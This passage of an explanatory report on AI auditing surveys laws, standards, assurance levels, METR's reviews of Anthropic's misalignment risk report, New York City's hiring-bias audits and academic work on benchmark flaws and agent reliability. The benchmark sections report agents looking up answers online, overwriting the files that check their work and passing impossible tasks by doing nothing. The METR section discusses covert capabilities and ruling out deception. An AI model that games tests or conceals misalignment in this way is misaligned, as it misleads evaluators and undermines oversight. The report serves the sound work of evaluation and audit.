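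An Illinois audit could therefore consist mostly of reading documents and interviewing staff. If a company promises a certain test for biological risk in its framework, the auditor can check that the company ran it, but the company may comply even if the test is weak. The framework must, however, describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Once a company writes AI 800-2, a voluntary guide, into its framework, it has to follow the guide, and an auditor will check that it did. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise very little.

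California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state officially recognises as competent. Developers do not have to hire one. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency could approve two IVOs with quite different methods, and a company could then hire whichever one it expected to be easier.

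According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, and the audits the bill covered would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither provision.

AB 1405, the companion law, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and sign a statement that they followed the law. These rules govern auditors' conduct but let them choose which tests to use.

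The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, and a research institute evaluates the results. The bill is now law, as Public Act 26-100. Accounts differ on what the organisations will check. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes checks for compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, while Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, describes checks against safety standards set by the state. Checking compliance with a privacy law may not require evaluating a model, so whether the pilot involves model evaluation may depend on how the department interprets its task.

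The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months, and would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Kalkar and colleagues list it as introduced in Congress in July 2026 and still a bill in October. If Congress passed it and the department made IVOs use CAISI's standards, the same government would for the first time both write the method and compel its use. The Illinois law already lets a developer satisfy it by complying with an equivalent federal law that the state has recognised.

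| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Who chooses the test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Developers that sign | The developer, within three general requirements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | The developer for its own tests, the auditor for the audit |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors that want recognition | Each auditor proposes its own |
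| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Auditors | The auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | Volunteers | The state sets what to check, with no common test named |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Large frontier developers, if passed | CAISI would write frameworks and standards |

None of the six names a particular test. Legislators have a good reason for this, since a benchmark written into law in 2026 could be saturated before the first Illinois audit. But two audits under the same law may then not be comparable, which makes them less useful to customers and researchers. Illinois reduces the problem a little by requiring developers to publish a redacted audit report that includes the auditor's methodology. California's IVOs have to send the state an annual summary of their methods. Researchers could use these documents to see how much auditors' methods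 differ, provided the companies and auditors don't redact too much. Some of those researchers may work for the auditors, because SB 813 lets academic institutions apply to become IVOs.

### Industry as the author

The laws do not specify a testing method, so auditors will probably look for a published one. Companies that build AI are well placed to write it because they know things about testing that outsiders learn slowly. OpenAI's advice on harnesses and budgets, for example, came with results from its own cyber ranges. A developer also knows which settings changed between two versions of a model and which tests its staff no longer trust.

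Companies can also revise a specification whenever they agree to, whereas an ISO committee may need years. Speed matters because details such as token budgets can soon be out of date. But Appia has so far only promised speed, and 13 companies with different interests may not agree quickly. Their differences could be useful, though, because Mastercard and Siemens buy AI as well as sell products that contain it, and buyers have reasons to want tests that expose a supplier's faults.

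Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers already have too much control over which questions evaluators ask. Most of the American measures concern frontier models and catastrophic risks. Illinois, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have the government act only on imminent risks of about this size. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the bill and fear that money and expertise will go into tests for such events, while few people learn to test the AI that businesses and public services use every day.

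The hardware shops' assistant is an example of what these laws miss. If it tells a shopper to mix bleach and acid, that advice may injure one person. Illinois's audit rule would probably cover the developer of the rented model. It probably wouldn't cover the software company that sells the assistant, or an accident of this kind.

This doesn't prove that developers set the agenda. California's legislators used the same figures in a 2025 law, and voters may well want their representatives to deal with the worst risks first. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI, and some of these could gain business if the law required tests of more ordinary products. Even so, their criticism is more convincing about the choice of harms than about technique. A rule on how to keep logs is much the same whoever writes it, and outsiders can check whether it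 works. But if the drafters never consider Spanish-speaking shoppers, an outsider who follows the finished standard has no reason to notice the omission.

Even technical rules can favour whoever writes them. For example, a clause requiring every evaluator to use one company's harness could help that company's models in every comparison. Customers and rival developers would probably notice and object. But nobody in an industry group has the same incentive to object when a specification leaves out a harm that falls on the public.

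Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers, not independent verification organisations (IVOs), decide which risks need independent checks. Developers could then supply much of the technical method without choosing its purpose. California's SB 813 follows this approach only in part. It requires the working groups that advise the state on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

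## How auditors apply the standards

An auditor has to turn a general standard into a finding about one product or organisation. Suppose the hardware chain asks for an independent audit of its shopping assistant, and the software company hires a firm to carry it out.

### From engagement to finding

The contract sets three criteria. The true rate of unsafe answers must be below 5%, by the one-sided rule in the earlier example. The filter must run in all 40 shops. Staff must review every safety complaint within two working days. The contract also sets the scope of the audit, which covers the finished assistant in English and Spanish, with a named version of the rented model and the instructions and filter settings in use on a given date. If the developer can replace the rented model without notice, the auditor needs to know before testing starts, because the finding may otherwise apply to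 a version no longer in use.

The auditor then plans what evidence to collect for each criterion. Only the first one needs an evaluation.

| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% unsafe answers | 650 new prompts, with answers graded by people | 17 unsafe answers (2.6%) |
| Filter runs in every shop | Settings from all 40 shops, and a test message in each | Off in 3 shops |
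| Complaints reviewed within two working days | Complaint log and interviews with staff | 21 of 24 on time |

The assistant meets the first criterion, which allows up to 23 unsafe answers to 650 prompts. But the auditor ran that test with the filter on, so the result doesn't cover the three shops where the filter was off. The auditor also can't rely on the complaint log alone, because a complaint that nobody recorded can't appear there as late. The auditor can ask shop staff which complaints they remember and check whether those are in the log.

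The software company has clearly failed the second criterion. It has also failed the third if that criterion is read literally, but auditors of management systems usually distinguish major failures from minor ones. Three reviews that were an hour late are minor failures. If one of them had concerned chlorine gas and taken two weeks, most auditors would call it major. The contract could define the difference in advance, though it is hard to foresee every case.

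An auditor may also be unable to reach a finding. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents an assurance framework that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed. Its four possible overall grades, from lowest to highest, are inadequate access to perform the evaluation, failure to meet baseline expectations, meeting the baseline without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice. The grade for inadequate access is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its result by withholding records.

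The client then sees a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The software company might show that one of the three shops had closed before the audit. It might also switch the filter back on in the other two, and the auditor could confirm this with a test message in each. But if the company rewrote the assistant's instructions after reading the 17 unsafe answers, the auditor would need new prompts to measure the improvement.

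If an audit report described only the repaired product, readers would not learn about the original fault. METR, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' reports on the risks of their models, handles revisions well. In March 2026 it published separate reviews of two versions of a report by Anthropic and recommended that readers use the review of the version it received first. In May METR judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It again published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

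Finally, the audit needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine periodic checks of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of software settings. In the shops' case, a new version of the rented model would make the finding lapse. New product sheets are harder to handle because the chain adds some every week, and somebody has to decide which changes count. Sheets for thirty new garden chairs would hardly matter, but sheets for a range of swimming-pool chemicals might.

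### What certifiers and laboratories have to do

The firm in this example could be a certifier, a testing laboratory or neither. ISO and IEC have separate standards for the first two.

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. Under those rules, the certifier first checks whether the company's documents and preparations are ready, then visits to see whether the company follows the documents. It returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know about the technology and its risks, and how to calculate the time an audit needs.

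A certifier visiting the software company might pick unsafe advice from its list of risks and ask who is responsible for that risk, when they last tested for it and what they did about the result. The company could cite the 650-prompt test in its answer, and the certifier would treat the test as evidence that the company follows its own procedure. The certifier would not have to rerun the test, and the visit itself would not produce a rate of unsafe answers.

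ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is much closer to the work of evaluating a model. A laboratory must be impartial, use competent staff, confirm that it can perform a standard method properly before relying on it, and validate any method it designs. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work, and monitor its results, where possible by comparing them with those of other laboratories. Its reports must state that the results relate only to the items tested.

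The standard also addresses the case of the three auditors who used different intervals and disagreed about assistant A. A laboratory that reports a pass or fail must document its decision rule, meaning how it allows for uncertainty. If the specification doesn't include a rule, the laboratory must agree on one with the customer. This sets the convention in advance, though the laboratory and customer could still choose a lenient one.

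ISO/IEC 17025 calls for measurements to be traceable to a reference, as a shop's scales are traceable to the kilogram through a chain of calibrations. No equivalent reference exists for judging whether advice is unsafe. A set of answers graded by several experts could partly serve as one, since each laboratory could check its graders against it, but the laboratories would first have to agree on the experts. An accreditation certificate lists the tests it covers, so a buyer should check that evaluating language models is among them.

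### Levels of assurance

Two auditors may reach the same finding after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much they are taking on trust. The levels are for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence | Position in January 2026 |
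|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; mainly about a particular system | Limited | The peak of current practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | Greater | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More claims checked directly, across systems, processes and risks | High, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
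| AAL-4 | Fewest assumptions of all | High enough to rule out deception that would change the finding | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer reports testing a model for biological risk with its safeguards switched off. At the lowest level of assurance, an auditor might read the report and accept the developer's description of the set-up. For more assurance, the auditor would ask for the logs and configuration files and interview the staff who ran the test. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the logs were genuine and came from the model the company uses. Possible evidence includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance records.

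Brundage and colleagues say the industry has yet to build full frontier auditing. When they wrote, most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave assessors more access usually did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Auditors had few standards to apply. The two highest levels also need techniques that don't exist yet, such as ways to verify facts about a model without exposing secrets that a rival could use.

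They also argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That requirement seems too strict for the shops' first criterion, because the auditor can count the assistant's unsafe answers without knowing how the developer trained the model. It is more persuasive for claims the auditor can't check by testing the assistant, such as a claim that the developer protects shoppers' conversations from theft.

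### What developers use outside assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, describes its members' practice in a report on third-party assessments. It gives three purposes.

One way to apply the standards is confirmation, in which the assessor examines work the developer has already done. The assessor may rerun a test, check whether it measures the right thing, or review the whole argument from the results to the decision to release a model. Rerunning a test can reveal a coding error, but it requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Checking what a test measures can show that a hacking exercise mostly rewards puzzle-solving, but it can't reveal mistakes that occurred while the test was running. Reviewing the whole argument can show that a developer treated an absence of evidence as proof of safety, but it relies on documents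 that may describe how safeguards were designed rather than how they work in practice.

For the second purpose, robustness, assessors use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion holds. These methods include attacks on the model's safeguards. The third purpose, supplementation, is to provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field.

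The Forum groups all three as third-party assessment, but they don't deserve equal weight. A specialist who helps build a biology test under the developer's control is doing a first-party check, and someone else would still have to confirm the result.

The Forum acknowledges that assessors lack technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so they design studies differently and their results are hard to compare. It says its report describes current and emerging practice and is not a standard. An auditor could use the three purposes to explain what kind of assessment a client had ordered, but would need other documents to decide how to carry it out.

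### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". It bases this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

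In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their assessment relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a review in 2025, METR also used other internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In the Forum's terms, the October review was confirmation of an argument, and it included no new tests of the models.

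Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

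METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter as well as the agreement itself. If the models are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. METR had made a similar point in March about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk from that model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents, which is evidence that isn't available before a model's release.

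Anthropic's division of its case into claims gave METR something definite to examine, but no shared standard defines "low" or prescribes how much evidence each claim needs, so the reviewers had to judge both. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing such claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might undermine human control. This is a strong objection to calling METR's review an audit, but a weaker objection to the review itself, which usefully distinguished a conclusion METR accepted from reasons it found inadequate.

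Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October misalignment review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's feedback. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, but the review was done under the earlier arrangement.

A second review, in November, drew on much more non-public data and covered the risks of AI automating research and development. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and the company could read the evidence differently even though the threshold had been written in advance. METR's *Independent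 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't easily decide between the two readings.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit's results and tell candidates about the tool.

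The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men for interview (30%) and 72 of 300 women (24%). Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1, and the women's ratio is 24/30, or 0.80. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

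American employment regulators have long used four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The women's ratio in this example only just reaches it. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still satisfy the audit requirement, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

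The formula lets readers compare audits, but employers have to decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool whose output replaces or overrules human judgement, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that gives the software's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight may conclude that it needs no audit.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80, and the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. An employer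 with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring software in general.

The state comptroller's office then audited the city's enforcement. Its *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

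The state's auditors and the city applied the same law to the same companies, so their results differed largely because of how thoroughly they checked. A more sophisticated bias measure would not have fixed this. To find out which employers should have had an audit, an inspector needs to know what software they use and how their recruiters use its output, and job adverts rarely include either.

### Assurance pilots in Pittsburgh and Singapore

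The Carnegie Mellon framework starts with those questions about how a system is used. An assessor interviews the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use the system, and those it affects. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades the system at each stage from the business case to monitoring after release. The grading table has separate rows for the process people followed and the outcome it produced, each with four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

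The researchers tried it on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for labelling business documents, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already abandoned its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so neither trial covered a product in full use.

The interviews revealed problems that a benchmark would have missed. One interviewee said the company had built the labelling tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. The team hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted concrete information on the tool's effects but had no way to get it. Staff had left both projects, and some who remained struggled to recall early decisions, which is a good reason to start audits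 sooner.

However, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews far more thoroughly than the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. With so little evidence about outcomes, a strict auditor would probably have had to give the lowest grade, "inadequate access". The first trial is also weak evidence that the grading table works, because the researchers designed the table using interviews from that trial.

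The table gives assessors a common list of subjects and a description of each level, but they still have to decide whether, for example, a system "mostly fits" into a business. Three of the six experts the researchers interviewed warned that inconsistent judgements could lead to errors. Having two assessors grade the same system separately would be a simple way to measure the inconsistency. One expert doubted that any organisation they had worked for would agree to an outside assessment.

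Singapore's pilot focused on testing applications. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI. Their report, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), advises testers to choose which risks to test based on the setting, and not to expect existing test data to be fit for purpose. It also recommends testing points inside an application as well as its final answers. In the hardware shops' case, this could show whether the search had found the wrong product sheet or the model had misread the right one.

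The pilot produced shared advice on planning such tests, but no single score for comparing the 17 organisations' applications. The Authority used the lessons in a draft starter kit covering four common risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. An auditor of the shops' assistant could start with that list, but would still have to write the questions about bleach and decide which answers were unsafe.

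## How academic researchers apply and test the standards

The auditor of the shops' assistant ran 650 prompts once and counted 17 unsafe answers, which was enough for a finding about one product. Starting with the same prompts and scoring rule, researchers can repeat the test to see whether the count holds, change the harness or the wording to learn what affects the count, and run the test on thirty other assistants. They can also investigate whether the prompts measure unsafe advice at all, which few clients would pay an auditor to do.

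### Repeating a test

Repeating a test is slow if every team has to rebuild it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, splits an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a solver (the steps by which the model attempts them) and a scorer. A researcher can replace only the solver and attribute a clear change in the score to it. METR's task format for AI agents packages each task's instructions with the code that builds the computer environment and the code that scores the result, so another laboratory can run its own agent on the task.

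Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks can produce a different score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, checked developers' published scores on a benchmark of software engineering tasks. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% (OpenAI had reported 57.7%) and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% (OpenAI had reported 52.4%). With a harness that gives every model only a command line, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and nano scored 37.4%.

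The harness also affected which company's model scored higher. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points, but Claude led by 6.2 points when CAIS ran both on the command-line harness. A customer who compares two companies' announcements may therefore be comparing harnesses as well as models.

### Comparing many systems

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Princeton University, was the largest academic effort to compare agents under the same conditions. The team tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000, using software that spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines and cut the time from weeks to hours. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same harness, which the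 paper calls a scaffold, on only two of the nine benchmarks.

In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower. The paper's abstract says that higher reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the count includes ties, and a similar split could occur by chance if extra reasoning made no difference. The result is good evidence that more reasoning did not always help the models of 2025, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

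Costs varied much more than scores. On a test of web navigation, GPT-5 with one harness cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how much the harness matters, though the two runs also used different models. Their more informative observation is that Claude models did better with one of the two harnesses and OpenAI's models did better with the other, so neither harness was neutral.

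The team also used a language model to search the logs and found some agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and others booking flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that uses the wrong card scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer, although the difference would matter a lot to a customer.

When researchers share evaluation tools, a flaw in one tool can affect everyone who uses it. The official software for TAU-bench (also written τ-bench), a customer-service benchmark, included a ready-made agent whose example conversations came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for their runs, and had to discard them.

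Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists 26,597 attempts, but according to its website, the team has paused adding new models while it studies reliability. The top scores belong to models from 2025, so a company choosing an agent in December 2026 needs newer results.

### Testing the test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two flaws that make a benchmark score an unreliable measure of an agent's ability. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability the task is meant to test, or fail despite having it. It lacks outcome validity if the scoring marks a failed task as a success, or a successful one as a failure.

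Researchers studied 17 widely used benchmarks, wrote a checklist and applied it to ten of them. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by changing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that check their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
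| KernelBench | Checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Scoring ignores irrelevant extra text, and the AI grader accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | 13 of 46 tasks depend on websites that have since changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. If the hardware chain had set 35% as the passing score on this test, it could have bought an assistant that never replied to shoppers.

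The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show that an agent could cheat, but they don't show that developers' published scores were wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from real agents' work, so they are better evidence that people had drawn wrong conclusions.

Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack involves making a database pause. The original benchmark counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never carried it out. This fault alone had raised scores by 32.5 points. Such faults would have led an auditor to overstate an agent's danger when using the old CVE-Bench, or its competence when using KernelBench.

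### Whether an agent succeeds every time

Even when a test is scored correctly, an agent that succeeds today may fail tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve reliability metrics in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task? | Five runs of each task |
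| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Five rewordings of each instruction, deliberate software faults, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Ask for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious is the harm? | An AI grader checks transcripts against rules, such as charging the right amount |

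The metric for consistent outcomes is simple:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The consistency score for a task depends on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while a second agent solves each of the ten tasks in four runs out of five. Both have 80% accuracy, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. Because the first agent always fails the same two tasks, its owner knows to give those to a person.

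The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose much faster over the period than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled deliberate software faults well, but many failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

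In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges should be compared with care because the reliability score includes robustness to software faults, where most agents were already close to 1 and had little room to improve. The four most accurate agents also had the most consistent outcomes, scoring 0.81 to 0.87. The results support the claim that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring reliability, but they are weaker evidence of how far reliability lags behind.

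Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that their choice of metrics was partly subjective. Because they published their method, outsiders could check it, which they can't do with an audit report that only the client can read. Four people independently noticed a mistake in the preprint's consistency formula. It scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers corrected this in the final version. They also closed three routes to GAIA's answers that agents could use, including a file in the agent's own working directory.

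### Stating the plan in advance

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, explains how to carry out the preregistration that the International Network's guide recommends. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Before collecting data, researchers submit their plan to a repository that records the date. In the final step, they publish the results and explain every departure from the plan.

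The protocol allows changes. If a pilot run shows that the grader can't read half the answers, the team should fix the grader and document the change. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, for example, lists its deviations from a preregistered plan. Readers should check that such a plan is dated before the results, not just before publication.

An audit contract can partly serve the purpose of preregistration, since it fixes the criteria before the test. But the contract is usually private, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditor tried another metric first. Preregistration is also less suited to exploratory research. For example, nobody could have planned to find the pause command in CVE-Bench's logs. Researchers can still publish such discoveries if they say they found them while exploring and, where possible, confirm them on new data.

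### Whether standards freeze a young science

Standards may not suit methods that change this quickly. A rule that seems sensible when a committee adopts it could later force evaluators to keep using a bad test.

The history of CORE-Bench gives this objection some support. In this benchmark, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested models with a standard harness, CORE-Agent, and in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then tried the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 78%, and to 95% after the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth. If a standard had required CORE-Agent, evaluators would have recorded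 42% for a model that could score more than twice as high.

The same case shows the value of a fixed baseline. Because the model and tasks stayed the same, the team could attribute the first 36 points to the harness and the other 17 to the corrections. Without the earlier run, the result would have looked like a breakthrough by the model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, so Claude Code wasn't better for every model.

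Later results make requiring a single harness look even less attractive. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The developer's own | 92.3% | 94.9% |

With CORE-Agent, Claude solved 19 more tasks than GPT-5.4. With each of the other two arrangements, GPT-5.4 solved one more than Claude, too small a difference to mean anything. The reasoning settings varied slightly between runs, but that is unlikely to explain the 19-task gap.

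A standard could therefore require one run with a common harness and let evaluators add another with the best harness they can find, as long as they report both. This works only if somebody pays for the second run. Researchers have a good reason to do so, because a large difference between the two results is worth publishing, but a company under audit has a reason only if it expects its score to rise.

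Shared benchmarks need maintenance. When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose its faults. Nadgir and colleagues later found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A committee could therefore approve a benchmark after careful checks and find two years later that better agents had made it unreliable. Once the tasks are corrected, new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. Evaluators can partly restore the comparison by running a few older models on the new version, as METR did when it enlarged its task suite.

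A benchmark can still be worth keeping in a standard when the top scores approach 100%, because it can reveal problems other than low accuracy. Accuracy on the corrected CORE-Bench could no longer separate the best agents, but when Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents on it repeatedly, they found that the agents succeeded 93% of the time while estimating their own chance of success at 32% on average. A business that told such an agent to ask for help whenever it was unsure would get many unnecessary requests.

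### From a research paper to an auditor's guide

The reliability study shows how a research finding can reach auditors. Its preprint appeared in February 2026, and on 31 March the researchers sent NIST recommendations in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They wanted NIST to widen what evaluators measure, as did the civil rights groups that asked for tests of discrimination.

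NIST's draft treats the number of trials as a setting: more trials cost more but reduce uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also ask NIST to recommend varying the wording and conditions, asking agents for their confidence, and reporting the worst outcomes alongside the average. They want evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unfit to act alone. The shops' assistant answers shoppers directly, so it would have to meet the higher standard for agents that act alone.

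The comment relied on the preprint, so its evidence on consistency probably contained the mistake that outsiders later found. The researchers say the general trend held after the correction. Still, if NIST had copied the formula into a standard, auditors would have marked agents down too heavily for a single failure.

The International Network, or NAAIMES (2026), mostly leaves tests of agents out of its July guide and refers evaluators to the study by Rabanser and colleagues and to METR's example protocol. Government bodies were therefore citing the study about five months after it appeared as a preprint. The citation doesn't oblige anyone to run a test five times, though NIST could still ask for repeated runs in its final version.

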